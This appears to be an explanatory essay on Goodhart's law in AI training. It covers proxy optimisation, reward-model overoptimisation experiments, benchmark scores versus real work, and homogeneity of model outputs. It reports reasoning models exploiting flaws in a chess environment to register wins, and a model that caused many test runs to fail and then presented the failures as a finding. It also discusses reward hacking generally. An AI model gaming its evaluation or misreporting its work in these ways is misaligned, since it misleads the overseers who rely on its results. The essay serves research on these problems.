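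Whether Actual Balance holds for an AI assistant depends on the task. Instructions for resetting a router don't need originality, and making them clearer would improve them, but a poem without originality has little value. Moral judgement matters in the manager's assessment of an employee, because a clear and courteous draft that misses the reason for his poor work could lead her to dismiss him unfairly. The same training could therefore make an assistant better for some uses and worse for others.

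### Rewarding one of two tasks

Economists had reached a related result almost thirty years earlier by studying employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills the tests covered.

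In the model, a teacher divides effort between tested skills and higher-level thinking, and the school can reward only the tested skills. She increases her effort on each task until the burden of one more unit equals its benefit to her. The result depends on whether the tasks are *substitutes*, where more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, or *complements*, where it makes further effort on the other easier.

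Suppose that each unit of effort on either task gives her 6 points of satisfaction, and that the cost to her of efforts t₁ and t₂ is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂

The last term makes the tasks substitutes. Without a bonus she puts 4 units into each. If the school adds a bonus of 3 per unit for tested skills, she puts 8 units into those and only 2 into higher-level thinking, an effect called crowding out. Reversing the sign of the last term makes the tasks complements. She then puts 12 units into each without a bonus, and the same bonus raises tested skills to 16 and higher-level thinking to 14.

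Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the school when it can't measure higher-level thinking at all. It is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of a little more effort on tested skills and on higher-level thinking. C₁₂ is how much more costly effort on one task becomes when effort on the other increases, and C₂₂ is how quickly higher-level teaching becomes more costly as she does more of it. With substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks. It can even be negative. With complements, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows.

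In the extreme case, the teacher cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it between tasks. Any bonus then moves all her effort to the tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best, even if the measure is accurate. They assume that people do some work willingly, so a teacher on a fixed wage still teaches. They offer this result as a reason why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. If a homeowner pays for speed, the builder may neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure.

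### Do the goods really compete?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to AI. They treat a model as dividing a fixed amount of computation among the qualities of its answer. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation determines this division. A quality with true importance w and weight r in the evaluation gets an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, so a quality outside the evaluation, where r is 0, gets only (1 − λ)w. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more computation than the best division would give them, and normally get less.

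This shows a shortfall from an ideal, which isn't the same as a decline. Suppose two qualities matter equally but only one is evaluated, with r = w and λ = ½, and the benefit of effort grows with its square root. The best division of 10 units of effort is 5 and 5, but the model puts 8 into the evaluated quality and 2 into the other. A more capable model with 30 units divides them 24 and 6. The neglected quality then gets three times as much effort as before, but still much less than the ideal 15.

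The result is different in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because only the proxy affects the outcome. If the limit on the squares rises from 100 to 400, the assistant ends at (14.1, 14.1, 0, 0), so the extra resources don't increase originality or moral judgement. A real assistant is probably somewhere between the two models. It learned to write from human text before anyone scored its answers, and some of what it learned may survive training that doesn't reward it.

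Both models assume scarcity. Wang and Huang justify this by noting that computation is always finite, but that doesn't show that originality and clarity compete for it. A shorter answer may be clearer and also take less computation. They accept that effort on an evaluated quality can also improve a related, unevaluated one, and say that this weakens the distortion without removing it. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), a study of systems that combine several models' outputs, likens the interaction between tasks in multitask models to how the qualities of an AI system's output depend on one another. So the qualities of an answer could be substitutes or complements, and only evidence about the particular qualities can show which.

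Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof is weakest at its first step, where originality falls and the score stays the same, because a scored good sometimes depends on an unscored one. An assistant that can't tell what matters in the manager's notes, for example, may be unable to write a draft that raters find clear. If clarity can never be more than twice as high as moral judgement, the highest score is at about (6, 7.5, 0, 3). Moral judgement ends at 3 instead of 0 because the score now depends on it indirectly, but originality still falls to 0. Moral judgement is also safe only up to the level at which it helps to raise the score, so an assistant that started with 6 points of it would still lose half of them.

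Competition between tasks is easier to establish for people, because an hour spent on one task isn't available for another. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their model of the economy on this limit, dividing human time between tasks that are currently measured and tasks that aren't. Cheap AI can change how people divide their time even if the rewards stay the same. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models machine-learning contests in which the organiser values creative work, but entrants can also raise their measured performance through mechanical work that AI has made easier. In the model, entrants put too much effort into the mechanical work. If mechanical work soon stopped raising the score, though, the time that AI saved could go to creative work.

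The mathematics therefore supports the claim about scores under two conditions. Strong optimisation lowers an omitted good if reducing it frees resources that can raise the score, and if there is enough of it to lose. Experiments are needed to determine whether originality and moral judgement meet these conditions in language models.

### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change. At each stage, the designer scores the attribute with the highest sensitivity and the one with the lowest, and holds the others fixed. From (3, 3, 6, 6), a designer could begin by scoring clarity and originality, which brings both to about 5.2. Scoring courtesy and moral judgement next brings both to about 4.7. After these two rounds, the value is just under the maximum of 20.

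The supplement to their paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), proves that this procedure converges on the best state, assuming compactness and diminishing returns. Value rises in every round but can't rise forever. It stops rising only when no resources are left over and all the sensitivities are equal. With diminishing returns, that state is the best possible.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this procedure requires. The designer must be able to measure every attribute, because any of them may need scoring at some stage. The designer must also know how each attribute affects true value in order to work out the sensitivities. The attributes outside the current proxy have to stay constant, which is hard to ensure if nobody can measure them. In the example, the second round depends on a good measure of moral judgement, and a developer who had one could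 have used it from the beginning.

These objections rule out the guarantee, but Neth agrees that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avoid failure. For example, a developer who notices that drafts have become bland can start to reward candour without knowing any exact sensitivities.

### Using several proxies

The developer can also score more things. If they add a good measure of originality to the assistant's score, with equal weight, the end point becomes (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0). Its value is 17.3 instead of 14.1, so in this example one extra measure recovers more than half of the ideal proxy loss.

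Neth objects that a set of proxies can still miss a good that none of them measures. Three reward models trained on strangers' comparisons may offset one another's errors about clarity, but none has any information about the employee's year.

Even a complete list of goods isn't enough if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade those things off differently than people would. Their example is a restaurant system trained to care about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. They show that maximising some of these proxies would sacrifice satisfaction completely. For the writing assistant, suppose the score includes all four attributes but counts clarity ten times as heavily as each of the others. The highest score is then at about (9.9, 1,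 1, 1), worth 12.8, which is worse than leaving originality and moral judgement out altogether. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but say they haven't shown them to be likely. A developer could avoid the worst of these proxies by testing different weights.

### Stopping when things get worse

The remedy that requires the least knowledge is what Neth calls "chill optimization", which means optimising until things start getting worse and then stopping. People need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, without having to measure it. On the route from (3, 3, 6, 6), stopping at the right moment gives the best possible state, and stopping somewhat late still leaves things better than at the start. Neth notes that experiments with reward models have found a similar rise and fall.

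Other theoretical work also supports restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a different model, that if a machine's capabilities are limited enough, a suitable proxy can improve on the status quo even when it conveys little information about the true goal. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers, which choose from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The penalty that keeps an assistant near its starting point in preference training has a similar effect, because moving further away can add more to the penalty than to the score.

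Stopping doesn't guarantee an improvement, because value may fall from the start, as it would if the assistant began at (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case the optimiser destroys a large amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in score before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is not to start. To get a better result, they have to assume that optimisation reduces omitted goods only as much as needed to raise the score.

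Neth points out that the harder problem is knowing when to stop optimising. The damage may appear late, and any decline may have another cause. Both difficulties apply to the manager's assistant. An unfair assessment may be discovered only when the employee appeals, months after the developer has finished training. Meanwhile, a new version may know more and make fewer mistakes, so users see an improvement even if its moral judgement has declined. Their ratings can't serve as a warning if they are part of the score. The developer needs other evidence, such as reviews of a sample of assessments by experts whose opinions aren't used in training.

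### Separating the tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, with stronger incentives in the first. For example, if one teacher covers basic skills and another covers higher-level thinking, the school can reward the first for test results without drawing the second away from work it can't measure.

A manager could divide her work with an assistant in the same way, deciding for herself what is fair to say about the employee and having the assistant correct the grammar. Nobody would then need to measure the assistant's moral judgement, because she wouldn't be relying on it. But this only works while the tasks stay separate, and an assistant that corrects her grammar can also suggest what to say about the employee.

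## What happens when a score tracks a good only in part

In the models above, the score either measured a good perfectly or ignored it. Most real scores fall in between. A rater comparing two essays may notice that one is more original, but her choice can also depend on how long the essays are, how confident they sound or what mood she is in. An assistant trained on such choices is partly rewarded for originality. How original it becomes depends on what kinds of mistakes the rater makes and how strongly the training optimises for her choices.

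### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

Suppose a scientist asks an assistant for fifty research plans and has an AI judge score them. The judge makes random errors, so the winning plan is probably a good one that the judge also overrated. This is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

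*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the same way. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better because the shortest leave things out. A reward model that learns this from answers of 50 to 400 words may keep rewarding length at 4,000 words, even though most readers would stop before the end. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as an example, and mentions optimised models that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

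In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Scientists who know a field well tend to cite more of it, so a long reference list is a sign of a well-informed paper. If an author has an assistant add forty references, the list grows but the author knows no more about the field. The proxy can fail even without extreme values, since even the first added reference adds nothing to the author's knowledge.

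In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. If a conference screened papers with a language model, an author could keep rewording a draft to raise its score without improving the research. AI systems can do this too. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite tests in which reasoning models were told to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

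The variants need different remedies. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces random error, but adding more judges doesn't correct a mistake they all make, such as taking a long reference list as a sign of knowledge.

### How much of a high score is luck

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to calculate. Let an answer's score m be the sum of its quality q and an error e. Suppose that q and e are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and equal variance. Then an answer that scores m has an expected quality of

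m / 2

The reason is symmetry. Quality and error have the same distribution, so if we know only their sum, we have no reason to expect one to be larger than the other. Their expected values must be equal and add up to m. With unequal variances, the expected quality is

m · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

so if the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 per cent of a high score is deserved.

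Suppose the scientist picks the highest-scoring of n plans, with score and quality both measured in standard deviations of quality. With 10 plans, the chosen plan has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected quality of 1.1. With 10,000, it has an expected score of about 5.4 and an expected quality of 2.7. The gap between score and quality grows from 1.1 to 2.7, so a scientist who took the score literally would overestimate the plan's quality by more. Under regressional Goodhart of this kind, only half of the expected gain in score is a gain in quality, but expected quality always rises with n.

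### When errors can be very large

This reassuring result depends on large errors being rare. A normally distributed error is more than five standard deviations above its mean only about once in 3.5 million answers. *Heavy-tailed* distributions produce extreme values much more often.

Suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and that the chance of it exceeding t is 1/t². One answer in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Quality is still normal, so it hardly ever exceeds 4, and nearly all of a score of 100 must come from error. Expected quality, where 0 is average, is about 1 for an answer that scores 4, about 0.3 for one that scores 10, and about 0.03 for one that scores 100. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers will typically score around 100, so choosing it is barely better than choosing at random, and the scientist would do better to choose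 among fewer plans.

Heavy-tailed errors can therefore make strong selection useless, but they can't make it harmful as long as they are independent of quality. A better answer always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one, so the winner is on average no worse than a random answer. Selection could do harm if whatever fooled the judge also made the answer worse, as thousands of words of padding would.

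A teacher who marks out of ten can't be wrong by more than ten marks, but a reward model's score usually has no maximum, so one odd phrase could in principle raise it enormously. Only experiments can show how much this matters in practice.

### Optimising against a reward model

To see when a proxy fails, researchers need to know the true quality of many thousands of answers, and asking people is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team used it to choose between pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, against the small models and checked the results with the gold one.

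They used two methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the assistant writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They varied the reward model's size while keeping the assistant at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. When they varied the amount of data, they kept the reward model at 12 million parameters. In all but one set of experiments, they removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point.

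With both methods, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised assistant and its starting point. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

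Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produced answers increasingly unlike those the reward model was trained on. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because quality would keep rising. Larger reward models and more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter assistant gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one, partly because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

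Restoring the penalty raised the small model's score at a given distance from the start, but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that replacing the reward model with a fresh one k times during training would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same in each round. This gives developers a reason to keep collecting new comparisons.

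The experiment measures how far a small model departs from the large gold model that trained it, but it can't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. If raters undervalue originality, for example, a gold model trained on their choices will score it too low, and an assistant could become duller without its gold score falling.

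### What later experiments changed

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same problem occurs in direct preference optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods of this type. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length wasn't the only thing these models were exploiting.

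Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. They proved that in a simple model with normally distributed quality, the expected gain can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting point, and M is the number of comparisons. This is the simplest case, in which every response suits every prompt. The reason for the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. The best anyone can do is to find the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of a set of normal values grows very slowly with the size of the set.

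Extra data therefore helps less and less. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by less than 40 per cent. The allowed divergence should also grow only with the logarithm of the data, so each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies the same small increase in divergence. A developer who allows more than this risks over-optimising.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, and one based on M itself explained only 57.1 per cent. The same pattern appeared when they added noise that reversed a third of the comparisons.

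These results give a rough estimate of how much pressure is too much for a given amount of data. Aouad and colleagues also cite ways to limit the damage, such as combining several reward models or adjusting their scores pessimistically. But the experiments still use a model in place of people, as in 2022, and they reweight or select answers from a fixed assistant instead of training it further. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with real training as the next steps.

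Gao and colleagues didn't expect their results to cover adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do this. The chess tests suggest this limitation has become more important since 2022.

### Same index score, different work

Benchmark scores are proxies too. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which, in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard.

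Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round, in October, had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score is the share of rubric items a model's work satisfies, and that Epoch could hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100 per cent. The leading models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

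The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone has to catch such mistakes, and Catalini and colleagues argue that this checking will limit how much AI output is worth.

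Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, and many include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train for the benchmark, as schools teach to a test. Only the last of these is a Goodhart effect. The others would make the index imperfect even if no developer tried to raise it, so the 17-point difference doesn't show that optimisation caused the divergence.

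We should expect two models with the same score to differ in quality. In the calculation with equal variances, the average difference in quality is 1.13 between two answers picked at random and still 0.80 between two with the same score. A combined score can also hide different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

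Rankings vary with the tasks used. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, although the model did badly at software engineering. Epoch's rubric is a better guide to work at Epoch than the index is, but it doesn't measure quality in general.

### Is there a limit in principle?

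Maier and colleagues argue from Goodhart's law that developers need a "principled limit" on how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because they can never close the gap between what they want and what they get. They say a trained model never fully achieves its objective, because its size, its data and the search for the best settings are limited. The objective also leaves out some of what people want, because their preferences are vague, inconsistent and often in conflict.

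Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on how strong optimisation affects the gap between a proxy and the true goal. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the gap, optimisation remains useful. As the gap's tail becomes heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the harm has no limit. Nobody can know which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues think that harm is a plausible default, because the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves open. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers should stop optimising early or restrict the capacity of their models. They also argue that people would lose control of AI systems without such a limit, but this requires further assumptions about the goals those systems pursue.

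The claim that some gap is inevitable is convincing, but it doesn't show that the gap has a heavy tail. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which case applies isn't evidence for the worst one. Some of the gap even helps the developer. When the search for the best settings stops short, a faulty objective has less influence on the model, which is why Maier and colleagues themselves recommend stopping early.

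The claim about the breaking point is partly right. Gao and colleagues could predict the later course of the best-of-n curve from its beginning, but only because they had a gold score to plot. Developers can't plot that curve for a good that nobody measures. Making the reward model larger did help, but the results give little support to restricting the assistant's capacity, since gold scores for assistants of two sizes peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

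The usual reply to such arguments is that optimising moderately for a decent proxy helps. In the calculation with normal errors, any amount of optimisation helps, and in the experiments quality rose before it fell. Manheim and Garrabrant say that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones. Maier and colleagues could accept all of this, because their argument concerns strong optimisation. The disagreement is about how close current systems are to the point where the proxy fails. The work on preference data suggests that this point differs between reward models.

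The reply is also about overall quality, which can rise while one part of it falls. In the four-attribute example, when the assistant starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), its originality has already dropped from 6 to 5 by the time its total value peaks. A developer who stopped at that peak would have an assistant that was better overall but less original than the one they started with.

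## Why language models give similar answers

Some of a model's habits show only across many answers, as with the love stories about a nurse. Researchers call similarity among a set of outputs *homogeneity*, whatever its cause. They can study it more easily than most unmeasured values, because anyone can collect a thousand answers to one prompt. Judging how much similarity is too much is harder, as is finding out how much of it comes from training models to raise scores.

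### Measuring similarity

Most studies compare texts by their *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model calculates from a text, so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings a and b is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| · |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers usually average it over many pairs of answers to the same prompt.

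Comparing answers by their embeddings takes little compute, but a cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't show whether two answers share an idea. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a human study in which people judged similarity by both content and form. Embeddings of whole answers captured content only partly and form hardly at all.

A more direct method is to label each answer with its main idea and count. If idea i makes up a share pᵢ of the answers, then

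p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

is the *collision probability*, the chance that two answers drawn at random share an idea. Dividing 1 by it gives the effective number of ideas. Ten equally common ideas have an effective number of 10. If one of the ten takes 91 per cent of the answers and the others take 1 per cent each, the effective number is only 1.2.

Every measure of similarity also needs a baseline. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and often a length, so they will look alike even if different people wrote them. The fairest baseline is people's answers to the same prompt, because the worry is that models' answers vary less than the human writing they replace or assist.

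### How familiar answers gain ground

Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency also appears in preference data. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The researchers then calculated the probability that each of two base models assigned to each answer. Raters tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful.

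Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

where q is the answer's true quality, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. (They add a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect the result.) Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

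Preference training, as described earlier, raises the average reward minus a penalty of β times the distance from the reference model. The distribution that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Putting the reward into this expression turns the familiarity term into another power of π₀:

π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Training then raises each answer's base probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. If raters favour familiar text even slightly, this power is greater than 1, and probability shifts from less common answers to those already most common, an effect called *sharpening*.

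Suppose an essay question has three equally good opening arguments, which the base model gives with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is 2, so squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The effective number of arguments falls from 2.2 to 1.5. With a power of 4, the first argument would get 94 per cent. The third argument becomes rarer even though it is as good as the others, and even if no rater dislikes it.

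Sharpening can also make different companies' models more alike. If two base models learned the same probabilities from overlapping web text, the chance that they give a student and her classmate the same argument is 0.46. Sharpening both models with a power of 2 raises that chance to 0.65.

The derivation shows the direction of the effect better than its size. It describes the result of perfect optimisation, which real training may not reach. Zhang and colleagues also estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Their estimates therefore don't give the power for any actual assistant. A rare answer can still become the most likely one if its quality is high enough. In the example, the third argument would need a quality advantage of about 3.6β over the first to become equally likely.

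Training can also concentrate answers without a preference for familiar ones. If α is 0 but one answer is better than another by 0.1, and β is 0.05, training multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other by about seven. When the penalty is weak, a slight preference can make nearly all the answers the same.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended prompts from real conversations with a chatbot and chose 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness.

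When a single model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, had an average similarity of 0.81. Both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though that is less surprising in models from one developer. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

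Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores match human ratings when a question has several good answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. They then compared the average human ratings with the scores of reward models and AI judges, and with the probabilities that language models gave the answers. The match was weaker among answers of similar quality and among those that raters disagreed about. If a developer trains an assistant on such scores, it may learn to prefer one answer over another that people like just as much.

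Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect score, because small errors matter more when answers have similar average ratings, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the raters disagree. The result shows that reward models are unreliable for choosing among good answers, but not that they favour the most typical one. The argument therefore also needs the evidence that raters prefer familiar text.

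### A stricter baseline

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-analysed answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Its main objection is that the original study used answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2, as the baseline for judging answers to the same prompt. Answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that simply because they stay on topic.

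They built a harder test from pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. They sorted the answers once with a clustering algorithm and once with labels from a language model. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.72 with the algorithm and 0.70 with the labels. Depending on the method, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

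The effect remains under the stricter baseline. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline may also hide some homogeneity, because models wrote all its answers and any shared style would make even different ideas look similar.

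Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the comparisons in 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors and a weaver in only 13.6 per cent, although the original paper had described "time is a river" and "time is a weaver" as the two main clusters. In the 43 older models' answers, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. Many rarer comparisons made up the rest.

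The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers still varied little, since four out of five contained the same idea. Much of the long tail came from models that offered several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.9. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example exaggerates how narrow the models are in general.

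People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and most would complete the phrase "as busy as a" the same way. Without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models exaggerate this similarity or reproduce it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them.

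Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the earlier version, in which the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters". In the current version, Jiang and colleagues' caption describes "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional picture. They also now warn that unrelated prompts aren't a matched baseline, and they present changes to training as one part of a broader solution.

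### Comparing models with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standardised creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people, and found the models' responses much more similar to one another than the people's were. The difference remained after they controlled for the structure of the responses (*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026). That control matters because models might look alike merely by formatting their answers in the same way. The tests are short and artificial, however, so the result may not apply to an essay that a student develops over several days.

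*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of comparing embeddings. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees named. When the prompt was to pick any word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The most popular answer was also the one that occurs most often in writing for only 14 of the 96 prompts, so the models weren't just reproducing word frequency.

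For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples of each for psychologists around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the top answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first responses. For trees, the figures were 95 and 31 per cent. The clearest exception was countries, because most of the students named their own.

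The two groups did slightly different tasks, and students at American universities are a narrow population. A more diverse group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. A more serious limit is that naming trees requires no thought. Parikh's results show that models share defaults when nothing in the request favours one answer over another. A student who tells an assistant about her family's money gives it a reason to depart from those defaults.

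Models are also not steadily becoming more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that from 2024 to 2026 each model's answers became more similar to one another, but not to other models' answers. Parikh found that newer versions gave more conventional answers in four of six major model families, while several of the latest Claude models gave less conventional ones. When he compared models of similar size across all six families, he found no clear trend.

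### Where convergence begins

Sharpening by raters' preferences can only happen during preference training. If it were the main cause of homogeneity, models should stay varied until that stage. Researchers can check this with open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, according to embeddings. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

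| Model and task | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |

In all three cases, the largest loss came before preference training. Preference training then removed much of what remained in two of them. In the third, the reasoning version Olmo 3 Think, little remained by that stage.

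Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the process begins even earlier. They first confirmed that four models already gave very similar answers to the 100 Hivemind prompts after supervised fine-tuning. Then they trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none of the thirty was about the topics they planned to test. For most of those topics, the model still tended to repeat one comparison.

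Next they added one example for each test topic. When the example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. When it used an odd one, such as "time is a sandwich", the model didn't adopt it, and 48 per cent of its time metaphors were still about rivers. It took five to seven copies of the odd example to change this.

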